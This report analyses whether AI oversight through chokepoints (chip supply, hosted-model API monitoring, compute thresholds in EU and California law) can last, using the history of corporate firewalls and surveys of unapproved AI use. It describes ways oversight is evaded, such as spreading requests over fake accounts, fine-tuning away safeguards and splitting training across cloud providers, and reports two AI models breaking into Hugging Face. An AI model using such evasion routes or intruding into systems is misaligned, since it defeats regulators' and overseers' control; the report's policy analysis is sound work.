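# Can AI Oversight Through Chokepoints Last? Evidence from Network Security, AI Services and Chips

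## What chokepoint oversight of AI is and how controls decay

A chokepoint is a point through which an activity must pass, so whoever controls it can watch or stop the activity. Customs officers rely on one when they inspect containers at a port instead of goods in shops inland. Company security teams relied on one when they put a firewall at the perimeter, the boundary between the company's internal network and the outside. AI has two main chokepoints. The first is the supply of chips, because developers need huge amounts of computing power to build advanced models and only a few companies make the chips that provide it. The second is the servers of a company that keeps its model in-house, because every user's request has to go through them.

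Chokepoint oversight appeals to regulators mostly for practical reasons. A few inspectors in a few places can cover a whole industry without burdening everyone else. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the computing power that goes into a model tracks what the developer spent, so a rule based on it falls on rich companies and spares small ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), one of the two main laws of this kind, gives the same reason in its opening findings.

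Both advantages last only as long as the activity has to pass through the chokepoint. A channel here means any route by which people or AI systems get or use a capability, whether or not anyone oversees it. Chokepoint oversight works when there are only one or a few channels and the overseer covers all of them.

### Training, inference and weights

In this report, an AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run a great deal of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, when a computer does arithmetic with the weights to answer a question.

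Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run the model on their own machines. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers use it through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often to give a smaller, cheaper model much of a larger one's ability.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run models. It is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a training run's compute is its total FLOP. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would keep about 5,300 of these chips busy for ten weeks. Real runs need more, since chips seldom work at their rated speed.

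Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips by the estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Inference for millions of users, though, adds up to more compute than training does. Compute controls aim at training because a regulator might notice ten thousand chips in one place but would probably miss a few dozen.

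### From chip factory to training run

The path to a trained model begins with chip design, where Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. The Taiwanese company TSMC then manufactures the large majority of the most advanced chips. It needs machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished chips go into data centres. Some AI developers own their data centres, but most rent, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The training run takes place on a cluster, thousands of chips wired together to work as one computer.

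Someone can intervene at each step. A government can block chip exports, as the United States has done with sales to China since 2022. A data-centre owner can check who is renting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record each customer's chip type, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. A cloud company could add up a customer's chip-hours and flag when the total neared a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer who split the job among several cloud companies would avoid detection this way. Finally, a law can require the developer to report the run.

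Sastry and colleagues rest their case for governing AI through compute on four properties, and each comes with a limit that they mostly concede.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building is visible in satellite images. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds the building still doesn't know what is running in it.

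Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Ideas are harder to restrict. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and published AI methods and weights are just as easy to copy.

Compute is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. In practice, regulators have used developers' self-reported numbers. Ansari's hardware paper found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had set up an independent technical way to check them.

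The last property is a concentrated supply chain. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival can't emerge quickly, though Sastry and colleagues say the market could change.

Some of these properties are more durable than others. Detectability, excludability and quantifiability come from chips being physical objects, and they should hold for as long as advanced training needs many chips in few places. Concentration depends on the current structure of the chip industry, which could change. These are also all properties of chips, but regulators worry about the models trained on them, and Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model low on both detectability and quantifiability.

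### From account to log

With hosted models, the overseer is usually the AI company itself. A customer opens an account by giving at least some contact and payment details, and the provider can ask for proof of identity or turn the customer away. The customer then gets a key, a secret string sent with each request to tie it to the account. When a request arrives, the provider's servers check the key and any limits on the account, and they may run the text through a classifier, a smaller program that flags dangerous content. The model then produces an answer, or a refusal if it has been trained to refuse such requests. Another filter can check the answer on the way out. The provider can also log the exchange, and its staff or software can later search the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. If they find something, the provider can suspend the account or call the police.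 Here, API monitoring means all of these checks on who uses a provider's hosted models and for what.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a companion to the hardware paper, rated twenty ways of overseeing models at the point of use and found that fifteen already use technology in commercial production. The rating means only that the technology is available, and it assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user is at most moderately skilled. A determined user can spread requests over many fake accounts. Someone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) can remove its internal safeguards, although the provider's outside checks may survive. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a government that runs the model itself.

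The two chokepoints also differ in scale. A cloud company that rents out training clusters has fairly few customers, all of them large and with jobs that last for weeks, while a model provider receives a huge number of small requests, many of them written by other programs. Reading what people ask a model is also much more intrusive than counting chip-hours, so privacy law is a bigger constraint on monitoring requests.

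The path exists only for hosted models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no account with the developer and sends it no requests to log.

### The thresholds in force

A training compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The two most important thresholds are in EU and California law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a US federal threshold of 10^26 operations, which ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

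The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre. The same duties apply to a model below the threshold if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

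The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept the 10^25 threshold, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and order corrections (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Gao also reports an incident from just before these powers began. OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post.

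The threshold for "systemic" AI models may still change. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own firms. The Commission can change it without reopening the whole law, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, but the Commission had still not committed to an update.

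California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other later changes by the developer. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives the same figure in July 2026. Any developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its intended uses and the restrictions on them. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

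The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to this group. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

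Neither law forbids anyone to train a model above its threshold. Heim and Koessler think thresholds should be used this way, as a first filter to help regulators decide which models to examine, while the choice of safeguards should depend on tests of what each model can do. So when a threshold stops working, governments first lose sight of which models deserve attention.

### Three ways a control decays

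It helps to distinguish three of the ways controls of this kind can fail. The grouping is this report's own.

Bypass is a form of decay in which activity moves to a channel that avoids the control. For example, if a town collects a toll at its only bridge and somebody builds a second bridge downstream, the toll collector may still count every car correctly while half the traffic uses the other bridge. In AI, a user bypasses oversight by leaving a monitored service for a downloaded model, as does a developer by training on smuggled chips.

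Loss of meaning occurs when the activity still passes through the control, but what the control measures no longer tracks the risk. Suppose a licensing office sorts motorcycles by engine size because a bigger engine has always meant a faster machine. Then engineers learn to get more power out of a small engine. The office still records every motorcycle's engine size correctly, but that figure becomes a worse and worse guide to its speed. Training thresholds are vulnerable to this through algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. They are also vulnerable through inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* points out that a developer can gain capability without adding training compute by letting a model work longer on each question, or by having it try many answers and keeping the best.

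Relaxation is decay in which the controller loosens a control because it is too burdensome. For example, an office building requires every visitor to sign in, but when the morning queue gets long and people complain, the manager tells the guards to wave through anybody who looks familiar. An AI provider relaxes its control in the same way if it drops an identity check because the check drives customers away. Raising a legal threshold is harder to classify. Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower a threshold, since better methods make small training runs more dangerous, and reasons to raise it, for instance if models just above it turn out to be harmless. Raising it because those models are harmless is a correction, but raising it to spare firms paperwork, as France and Germany wanted, is relaxation.

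One development can cause more than one kind of decay. A small model distilled from a large one may fall under a training threshold despite being nearly as capable (loss of meaning). If its developer then publishes the weights, people can also use it where no provider is watching (bypass).

These kinds of decay call for different repairs and leave different traces. A controller who faces bypass has to reach the new channel or leave it uncontrolled, while one whose measure has lost its meaning needs to measure something else. Relaxation calls for a less burdensome control, or for someone willing to bear the burden of the old one. It is also the easiest to spot, since somebody decided on it. Loss of meaning comes to light only when someone tests the risk directly and compares the result with the official measure. Bypass is the hardest to see from inside, because the controller's records are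 accurate and complete for the one channel they cover.

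## The historical record: how company networks outgrew the firewall

The company network is the best-documented case of a chokepoint becoming less effective. In about 1988, large firms began to put one guarded gateway between their own machines and the internet. In 2022, the US government told its agencies to stop trusting traffic just because it came from behind such a gateway. Engineers wrote down their doubts from the beginning, so each warning can be dated and checked against what happened.

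### One guarded gateway

In November 1988 a self-copying program known as the Morris worm slowed the internet, but AT&T's internal network escaped. Cheswick (1990), in *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, explained that the company's only official link to the internet was a single machine, which ran neither of the two programs the worm exploited. The machines behind it were much less secure. A sweep of 1,300 computers inside Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, found over 300 with at least one well-known security hole.

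The case for the firewall is that one machine is easier to keep secure than hundreds. In *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Wack and Carnahan (1994) pointed out that securing even one computer was demanding, and that anyone securing many would make mistakes. When somebody discovered a flaw in networking software, a site without a firewall had to fix every exposed machine quickly. A site with a firewall could keep its special security software in a single place and log who connected to what.

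Braden, Clark and colleagues (1994) were more critical of firewalls in *Report of IAB Workshop on Security in the Internet Architecture*. They saw firewalls mostly as a reaction to the administrative problem of configuring many machines well, and thought they would generally be unnecessary if someone solved that problem. A badly run machine behind the firewall got the best protection the organisation had, while the best-run machine got almost no extra protection and a worse connection. Firewalls were therefore most useful to big organisations with many poorly administered computers, and there were a lot of these.

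Data crosses the internet in small chunks called packets. Each packet has a header that gives its source address, its destination address and, usually, a port number, which identifies the program on the receiving machine that should get the packet. By convention, each common application had its own port: 21 for file transfer, 25 for mail and 80 for the web. The simplest kind of firewall, a packet filter, compares each header with a list of rules. One rule might let anyone outside reach the mail server on port 25, and the next might block all other traffic from outside.

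*Network Firewalls*, a survey from the 2000s by Ingham and Forrest, describes two stronger kinds of firewall. A stateful filter keeps a record of the connections that insiders have opened, so it can admit genuine replies and drop packets that only look like replies. A proxy accepts the connection itself, checks that the traffic follows the application's rules, and then opens a second connection on the user's behalf. Proxies are more secure but slower, and every application needs its own.

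All of these require all traffic between the two networks to pass through the firewall, a condition that Ingham and Forrest include in their definition of one. That was a fairly reasonable hope in the early 1990s. Most staff worked at desks in company buildings, links to the internet were few, and the port number was a decent guide to the application.

Even then, Cheswick admitted, AT&T had a second, unguarded link to the outside during the worm's outbreak. The company was lucky that few people at the other end knew of the link and that they had shut their machines down before the worm could cross. He also complained that the existing gateway, which his colleague Dave Presotto had set up, made the network "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". The replacement he described used two machines. The inner one accepted only three kinds of request from the outer one, so an intruder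 who captured the outer machine would still have little to work with. But insiders could still import infected programs, and Cheswick's best answer was to keep scanning the internal machines for holes.

Nearly all the objections to firewalls were known by the end of 1994. Some engineers at Braden and colleagues' workshop thought firewalls created a false sense of security and made people careless about everything behind them. Wack and Carnahan warned that an employee could carry out data on a tape, that attackers could get around the firewall through an unguarded modem, and that the new World Wide Web did not fit well with firewall policies. They still recommended firewalls, which seems reasonable given the state of the machines at Bell Labs.

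### How web traffic emptied the port number of meaning

Port numbers are a convention, and nothing forces a program to follow it. Companies had to leave the web's port open so that their staff could browse. For software developers, the easy way to make a product work across company firewalls was therefore to wrap its messages in HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages.

Microsoft made a selling point of SOAP's ability to get through firewalls. Its documentation for SOAP, a way for programs on different machines to call each other, assured developers that these calls would have no trouble getting through because most firewalls let HTTP pass. In February 2002, the security newsletter Crypto-Gram quoted that passage and called for Microsoft to withdraw the product. Veillard (2002) forwarded the item to a software developers' mailing list. Another issue of Crypto-Gram had objected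 that firewalls blocked this sort of traffic from untrusted sources for good reasons, and that sneaking it through defeated the purpose.

The objection had little effect. *On the use of HTTP as a Substrate* (Moore, 2002), guidance for designers of internet protocols, listed HTTP's ability to get through firewalls among the reasons people had for building on it. The practice was familiar enough that the internet's standards body published a joke protocol for it, the "Firewall Enhancement Protocol", on 1 April 2001. In *Crustacean security still gets in real security's way*, Bradner (2007) recommended the protocol to his readers as one way to tunnel through firewalls, with a hint to look at its date.

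This is a nearly pure case of loss of meaning. The packets still went through the gateway, and the firewall still read port 80 correctly. But traffic on port 80 had once meant that somebody was reading a web page, and now it could mean file sharing or one company's program sending commands to another's. Firewalls helped cause this, because developers moved to the web's port largely when other ports were blocked. Ingham and Forrest call this co-evolution. As a second example, they note that newer applications have the inside machine open the connection, because firewalls are usually less strict about traffic that insiders initiate.

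*Deep Packet* (2017) cites studies in which port numbers were enough to classify only 30% to 70% of internet traffic. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (January 2026) describes identification by port as largely obsolete. Both works cover internet traffic in general, so the figures don't directly give a failure rate for company firewalls, but a packet filter that goes by port numbers relies on the same field.

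The obvious fix was to inspect the contents of traffic as well as the headers, and Ingham and Forrest reported that more organisations were buying web proxies to do this. But encryption limited the approach. *Distributed Firewalls* (Bellovin, 1999) noted that a firewall generally doesn't have the keys to end-to-end encrypted traffic, so it can detect little more than that two machines are communicating. Bellovin's doubts are harder to dismiss because he had helped set up AT&T's first gateway.

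Attackers also used the traffic that firewalls had to let through. A firewall that blocks all mail is useless, so mail became a standard way to deliver hostile programs, such as the "I Love You" message and the Sobig worm. The Code Red and Nimda worms attacked web servers, which have to accept connections from strangers.

### Laptops, partners, phones and cloud services

Remote access put pressure on the perimeter almost as early as the web did. Avolio and Ranum (1994) described a system for a client whose staff wanted to reach their files and e-mail from home, a hotel or an airplane. The usual solution became the virtual private network, or VPN, an encrypted tunnel across the internet that makes a distant laptop behave as if it were plugged in at the office.

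A VPN keeps the gateway chokepoint in the path, but Ingham and Forrest note that it also makes a laptop in an internet café count as being inside the firewall. An attacker who takes over the laptop can then reach the entire internal network. Ingham and Forrest added that attackers were already targeting home users for this purpose. Bellovin had pointed out that the company's firewall doesn't protect the laptop when the tunnel is off, so an employee can pick up an infection while browsing at home and bring it in through the tunnel the next morning.

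VPNs are another case of loss of meaning. The laptop came through the approved entrance with valid credentials, but being inside the network no longer showed that a machine was in a company building and supervised by company staff. Unapproved connections were a case of bypass. Wack and Carnahan noted in 1994 that modems had become fast enough to carry a full network connection, so one modem under a desk could act as a second gateway. In March 2001, a post on the Firewall Wizards mailing list, a forum for people who ran firewalls, called it trivial for anyone to open a new way in by tunnel, wireless or dial-up without the administrator finding out.

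Companies loosened their firewalls to work with business partners. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) draws on archives and interviews with four security chiefs from this period. The oil companies among their employers needed data from the firms that did seismic surveys and maintained the rigs, and had their own staff working at other companies' premises. Each arrangement needed an exception in the firewall. Paul Simmonds, who ran security at AstraZeneca, remembered 137,000 active addresses inside the perimeter and 2,500 undocumented firewall rules whose purpose he did not know.

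That is one man's recollection, some two decades later, and he had a case to make. Configuration data gives it some support. *SoK* (2016), an analysis of how protocol designers handle security, cites Avishai Wool's study of real corporate firewalls, which found that they often enforced rules that broke well-established guidelines. Some of those rules were presumably mistakes rather than decisions to relax the firewall. Still, the AstraZeneca story shows how relaxation can go unnoticed even when people decide on each step. Someone approved, or at least typed in, each of the 2,500 rules, but nobody ever decided on all of them together. Bradner thought that tunnels for partners could leave a perimeter firewall "almost useless".

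Phones and cloud services then removed the gateway from the path. *The “De-perimeterization” of Networks*, an article from about 2007 by Dubrawsky, a Microsoft security adviser, already listed mobile phones with business functions among the pressures on the perimeter. A phone on a mobile network reaches the internet without using the company's connection. Cloud services moved the company's documents onto the provider's computers. When an employee at home opens one of those documents on a phone, neither the device nor the document is behind the firewall, so the firewall doesn't log the access even when it is working correctly.

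When employees use the same cloud service from the office, their traffic does go through the gateway, but it is encrypted web traffic. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* points out that the address it goes to may belong to several unrelated services at once. A rule that blocks the address may therefore block things the company needs. So a single product could cause bypass when employees use it from home and loss of meaning when they use it in the office.

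It also became much easier for staff to get their own software. The motive for shadow IT, software that employees use for work without their employer's approval, is older than the cloud. Avolio and Ranum remarked in 1994 that when security is cumbersome, legitimate users often find ways around it to get their work done. An employee who wanted an unapproved connection at that time needed a modem, a phone line and some skill. Cloud software required only a browser and a payment card, so a department could be using a new file-sharing service within hours.

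Everyone except the security team consents to this kind of bypass. The users aren't trying to do harm, so a good approved alternative might win them back, whereas it wouldn't interest an attacker. Employees can get around a ban enforced only at the gateway by using their phones. The practitioners' accounts explain why and how employees might evade a ban, but they include no count of how many did and no measure of how much bans reduced the practice, so they can't support an estimate of the evasion rate.

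### The Jericho Forum and its critics

Customers turned these complaints into a campaign. Security chiefs at several large companies, most of them in Britain, began to meet in the summer of 2003 and formally set up the Jericho Forum in January 2004, according to Howells's *World without frontiers*, a magazine article from about two years later. The forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell down, had people from BP, Royal Mail, Rolls-Royce, Procter & Gamble and Qantas on its board.

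The Forum called this change de-perimeterisation. Spencer and Pizio trace it to a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of Royal Mail, who had been thinking about cash machines. Some machines contain a capsule that sprays ink over the banknotes if a thief breaks in. Stained notes are worthless to the thief, so the bank can use lighter, less fortified machines and put them in more places. Measham's lesson was to protect the valuable thing itself and worry less about what surrounds it.

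Howells lists three causes the Forum gave for the perimeter's erosion. Attacks were arriving inside e-mail and web traffic, which the firewall had to let through. Software vendors were wrapping their own protocols in web protocols. Businesses that found the perimeter in their way were making holes in it and would eventually go around it. The first two are cases of loss of meaning, and the third starts as relaxation and becomes bypass.

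The members insisted that they were describing a change that was already happening, more than proposing one. Paul Dorey, a founder who ran security at Barclays and then BP, recalled people asking how he intended to de-perimeterise. He answered that they were already doing it and would do more of it every year. If the trends continued, he expected to have a broken system of control within about three years.

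The Forum proposed moving the checks closer to the data, with encryption, better ways to establish who a user was, and firewalls on individual devices. Many of the necessary products existed only in a basic form or didn't work together, so the members used their buying power to influence vendors. As Simmonds remembered it, they told vendors that thirty global organisations with very large budgets were ready to buy whatever met the Forum's principles. They also ran a design competition. The winning entry, *The Jericho Forum* (Olovsson and Bodley-Scott, 2005), proposed an architecture in which every system defends itself against network attacks and a shared service handles logins. Any large company has many old servers that nobody can modify, and under this design those would either work with reduced functions or need extra equipment in front of them.

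The Forum surveyed its own members in 2007. Security Today's *Survey Reveals Growing Awareness of Need for De-Perimeterization Solutions* reported that nearly 60% of them responded, but did not give the number. Nine in ten respondents worked for global companies, 73% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, and two-thirds were European. Half were already putting de-perimeterisation measures in place, and three-quarters agreed that doing so would help their company meet its business goals.

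When respondents were asked where their security strategy was focused, 25% chose data, 15% applications, 10% network boundaries, 2% firewalls and 42% "all of the above". Together, the last three answers show that 54% of a group set up to argue against the perimeter still gave it a place in their strategy. The respondents had also chosen to join a campaign, and their companies were rich enough to act on it. The survey is therefore decent evidence that some large firms had begun to move away from the perimeter by 2007, but it doesn't show what ordinary firms were doing.

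Critics objected to the programme on several grounds. In February 2005 the TaoSecurity blog post *The Jericho Forum* agreed that individual machines should be able to defend themselves, but argued that no company would or should abandon firewalls on which it had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned that without internal barriers, little would stop a worm from spreading once it got into a company, so it was better to have both strong machines and a perimeter, even a porous one.

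Others doubted that the Forum had anything new to offer. Chris Hoff of Crossbeam Systems told Howells that de-perimeterisation was ordinary risk management under another name. Faizel Lakhani of ConSentry Networks agreed with the Forum about the problem but thought companies couldn't wait years for standards to solve it. David Emm of Kaspersky Lab pointed out that a company could stop many e-mail worms at the gateway just by blocking attachments that contained programs. All three worked for firms that sold security products, so their views call for some caution, although Emm's point is correct.

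Information Age's *The Jericho Forum’s demolition framework*, from about 2008, reported that some people had dismissed the Forum's vision as "unworkable, even irresponsible". The magazine thought the Forum had nearly won the intellectual argument but was making slow progress in practice. It attributed the slow progress to the biggest security vendors making much of their money from conventional firewalls and anti-virus products, and to the companies that had made the new approach work having resources and market power that few others could match.

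The Forum expected firewalls to fade as safer ways of connecting arrived, and denied wanting companies to remove them at once, so part of this quarrel was about a position it didn't hold. Dubrawsky also explained that de-perimeterisation did not mean dismantling all security at the edge. The critics have so far been right on the narrower point that firewalls would not disappear, but the Forum won the argument that a machine's place on the network was not a good reason to trust it. Lakhani's remark about the pace of standards also turned out to be fair. The Forum declared success and merged into a larger industry group in 2014, six years before the official standard arrived.

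### From one gateway to a check on every request

Bellovin had sketched the technical answer in 1999. In his "distributed firewall" the company still writes one central policy, but each computer enforces it. Machines identify each other with cryptographic certificates, so it doesn't matter where they are. In his example, an ordinary firewall lets outsiders reach only the mail gateway, but any machine inside can connect to any other machine's mail port. With a distributed firewall, every internal machine accepts mail connections only from the machine holding the gateway's certificate, so an attacker who captures one desktop computer can't use flaws in the mail software to capture the rest.

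A year later, Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues reported in *Implementing a Distributed Firewall* that they had built one. They warned that partner networks, telecommuting and faster lines were threatening to make the conventional firewall obsolete. Few companies adopted the design at the time. It required software on every machine, and companies had turned to firewalls to avoid managing every machine.

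Google had a stronger motive than most because, late in 2009, it discovered that intruders had broken into its corporate systems and stolen intellectual property. Over the following years it responded with BeyondCorp, a programme that removed the privileges of being on the internal network, so a laptop in a Google office got no more trust than the same laptop in a café. Employees reached company applications through a proxy that checked the user's identity and the device's state. Google could do this partly because, unlike the average firm, it had excellent engineers and wrote much of its own software.

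In 2010 John Kindervag, a market analyst at Forrester Research, published two papers on what he called zero trust, and the name stuck. According to Spencer and Pizio, the papers contained little that would have been new to a follower of the Jericho Forum, and Kindervag credited the Forum in a footnote. The US Department of Defense had meanwhile worked on a similar idea called Black Core, which used end-to-end encryption so that a network could extend into hostile territory.

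When an employee asks to open a payroll file under zero trust, the system generally checks the employee's identity, usually with more than a password, and the condition of the device. It then looks up whether the employee may open the file and, if so, grants access to that file alone. It also records what happened. When the employee asks for something else, the system makes a new decision. Simmonds described the change as shrinking the perimeter until it protects a single thing, and he thought that at that point there was effectively no perimeter left.

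In effect, the company has replaced one big chokepoint with many small ones. The new checks apply to the employee using a phone at home, because they control access to the payroll file wherever the request comes from. But they work only for files and applications that the company controls, so they don't cover payroll figures the employee has copied into a personal account at an outside service. Zero trust therefore deals with much of the damage from laptops, partners and approved cloud services, but less of the damage from shadow IT.

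NIST published its definition of zero trust in August 2020 in *Zero Trust Architecture*, which acknowledges the Jericho Forum's work. In May 2021 President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity gave federal agency heads 60 days to write a plan for adopting the approach. A January 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office then required agencies to meet specific goals by the end of September 2024.

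How long did all this take? It depends on which warning comes first.

| Warning | Years to NIST's 2020 definition | Years to the 2022 mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheswick on the soft interior, 1990 | 30 | 32 |
| Wack and Carnahan on modems and insiders, 1994 | 26 | 28 |
| Bellovin on partners, telecommuters and encryption, 1999 | 21 | 23 |
| Jericho Forum founded, 2004 | 16 | 18 |
| Kindervag's zero trust papers, 2010 | 10 | 12 |

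Bellovin's 1999 article is probably the fairest starting point, because it argued that the assumption behind the gateway was failing and named most of the reasons. Cheswick had worried about what would happen if someone got through the gateway. Counting from Bellovin's article, it took about 21 years to get from a clear diagnosis to an official definition of the replacement, zero trust. NIST took 26 years to get from its guide to firewalls to that definition.

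Firewalls kept blocking many attacks during these intervals, and half of the Forum's respondents said they had started to change course by 2007. The delay mainly affected organisations that wait for an official standard before they act, including most governments. A working distributed firewall existed in 2000, so the technology wasn't the main obstacle. Companies had old servers they couldn't change, firewalls they had already paid for, and vendors with little reason to hurry.

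### What became of the firewall

Companies still use firewalls, but for a narrower purpose. Bellovin gave the reasons in the same article that explained why firewalls had declined. Most security problems come from faulty code, which encryption doesn't fix. Nine of the 13 security advisories that the main US incident-response centre issued in 1998 concerned buffer overflows, a single kind of programming error. A firewall keeps strangers from reaching most of the programs that contain such errors. It also shields old applications that can't do proper authentication and that nobody is going to rewrite. For more than ten years Bradner had written columns against relying on the perimeter, but he told readers not to turn their firewalls off, and he wanted more of them placed close to the servers.

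The firewall can still do these jobs because they never required it to inspect everything. It only has to block crude outside attacks on the machines behind it. Simmonds made this point in 2004 when he called the border a sieve that kept the lumps out, meaning amateur attackers and floods of junk traffic. But companies can no longer assume that whatever is inside the firewall is trustworthy.

An old control can also become a security risk. Bellovin observed that a single gateway is a single point of failure, and that an attacker who overloads it can cut off everyone behind it. Remote-access devices are a greater risk because they must be reachable from the internet and also connect to the internal network. In January 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect certain Ivanti remote-access products within about two days, because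 attackers were exploiting flaws in the devices that were supposed to keep them out. This one case does not show how often such failures happen, and agencies could reconnect the products after resetting and updating them.

Ingham and Forrest cite the observation that security behind a firewall tends to get worse over time unless someone keeps the internal machines up to date. According to *SoK*, firewalls also let the designers of new protocols more or less ignore security threats, because they presumed that the firewall would reject anything untrusted. When the perimeter weakened, companies were left with years of software whose designers had counted on a strong one.

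By the 2010s, people commonly said that the perimeter was dead. Spencer and Pizio treat that claim as partly a persuasive story. The Jericho Forum announced that de-perimeterisation "has happened, is happening, and is inevitable", a claim that could not be proved wrong at any date and left listeners no option but to join in. Cheswick had coined the image of a network hard on the outside and soft in the middle as a warning, and the first defenders of the perimeter knew its faults well. Kindervag nevertheless wrote that an earlier generation had wanted its networks that way. Portraying that generation as naive made zero trust look like a bigger break than it was and made it easier to sell.

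Spencer and Pizio don't deny that the technical pressures were real, and the evidence on port numbers, laptops and partner links doesn't depend on anyone's account of events. Their sources are mostly the Forum's own archive and founders, who would naturally put the Forum at the centre. But their reading is a useful check on the slogan, because much of the testimony that the perimeter had failed came from people who wanted companies to buy something else, and much of its defence came from people who sold firewalls.

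## Surveys and usage data: AI tools that employers have not approved

The practitioners who watched cloud software spread through companies left almost no figures on how many employees used it without permission. There are many figures for shadow AI, the AI version of shadow IT, but they range from about a quarter of workers to about four-fifths, mainly because the pollsters counted different things.

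### Five surveys and what they counted

Most of the surveys come from companies with something to sell. Gartner (2025) sells technology advice to firms. 1Password (2025) and Okta (*AI Agents at Work 2026*, 2026) sell software that controls who can log in to what. BlackFog (2026) sells tools that stop data from leaving a company. Lenovo, whose survey HCAMag reports in *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, sells computers and workplace IT services.

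| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders, March to May 2025 | The organisation suspects, or has evidence, that staff use prohibited public AI tools | 69% of organisations |
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries, published October 2025 | The worker uses unapproved AI tools | 25% (US) to 30% (Singapore) |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US workers at firms with over 500 staff, November 2025 | The worker uses AI tools that the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
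| Lenovo, via HCAMag | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | The worker uses AI outside the IT department's oversight | One-fifth to one-third |
| Okta | 492 knowledge workers, all recent AI users, March 2026 | The worker has ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval | 52% |

The 69%, the highest figure in the table, is a share of organisations. A company of 10,000 people counts towards it even if its security chief only suspects that a few of them use a banned chatbot. Okta's 52% is the share of AI users who had used an unapproved tool at least once. Only 24% said they did so regularly, which is close to 1Password's result.

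The gap between the 1Password and BlackFog figures is harder to explain, since both companies asked about current use of unapproved tools. BlackFog polled only firms with more than 500 employees, which may be more likely to have a list of approved tools. Commercial interest can't explain the gap, because both sponsors gain from a high number. But that interest is a reason to treat all these figures as more likely too high than too low.

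"Unapproved" is also ambiguous. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, a blog post, notes that the share of employees using unapproved tools rises both when staff adopt something new and when the employer has not yet classified a tool already in use. In Okta's survey, 57% of workers found their employer's AI policy unclear, hard to find or non-existent, so many of them may have used a tool without approval but broken no rule.

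The country figures deserve little weight. Americans were the least likely of five nationalities to use unapproved AI in 1Password's survey, at 25%, and the most likely of seven in Okta's, at 67%. If the workers in Okta's survey were spread across countries in the same proportions as its full sample, they included only about 110 Americans and 50 French people.

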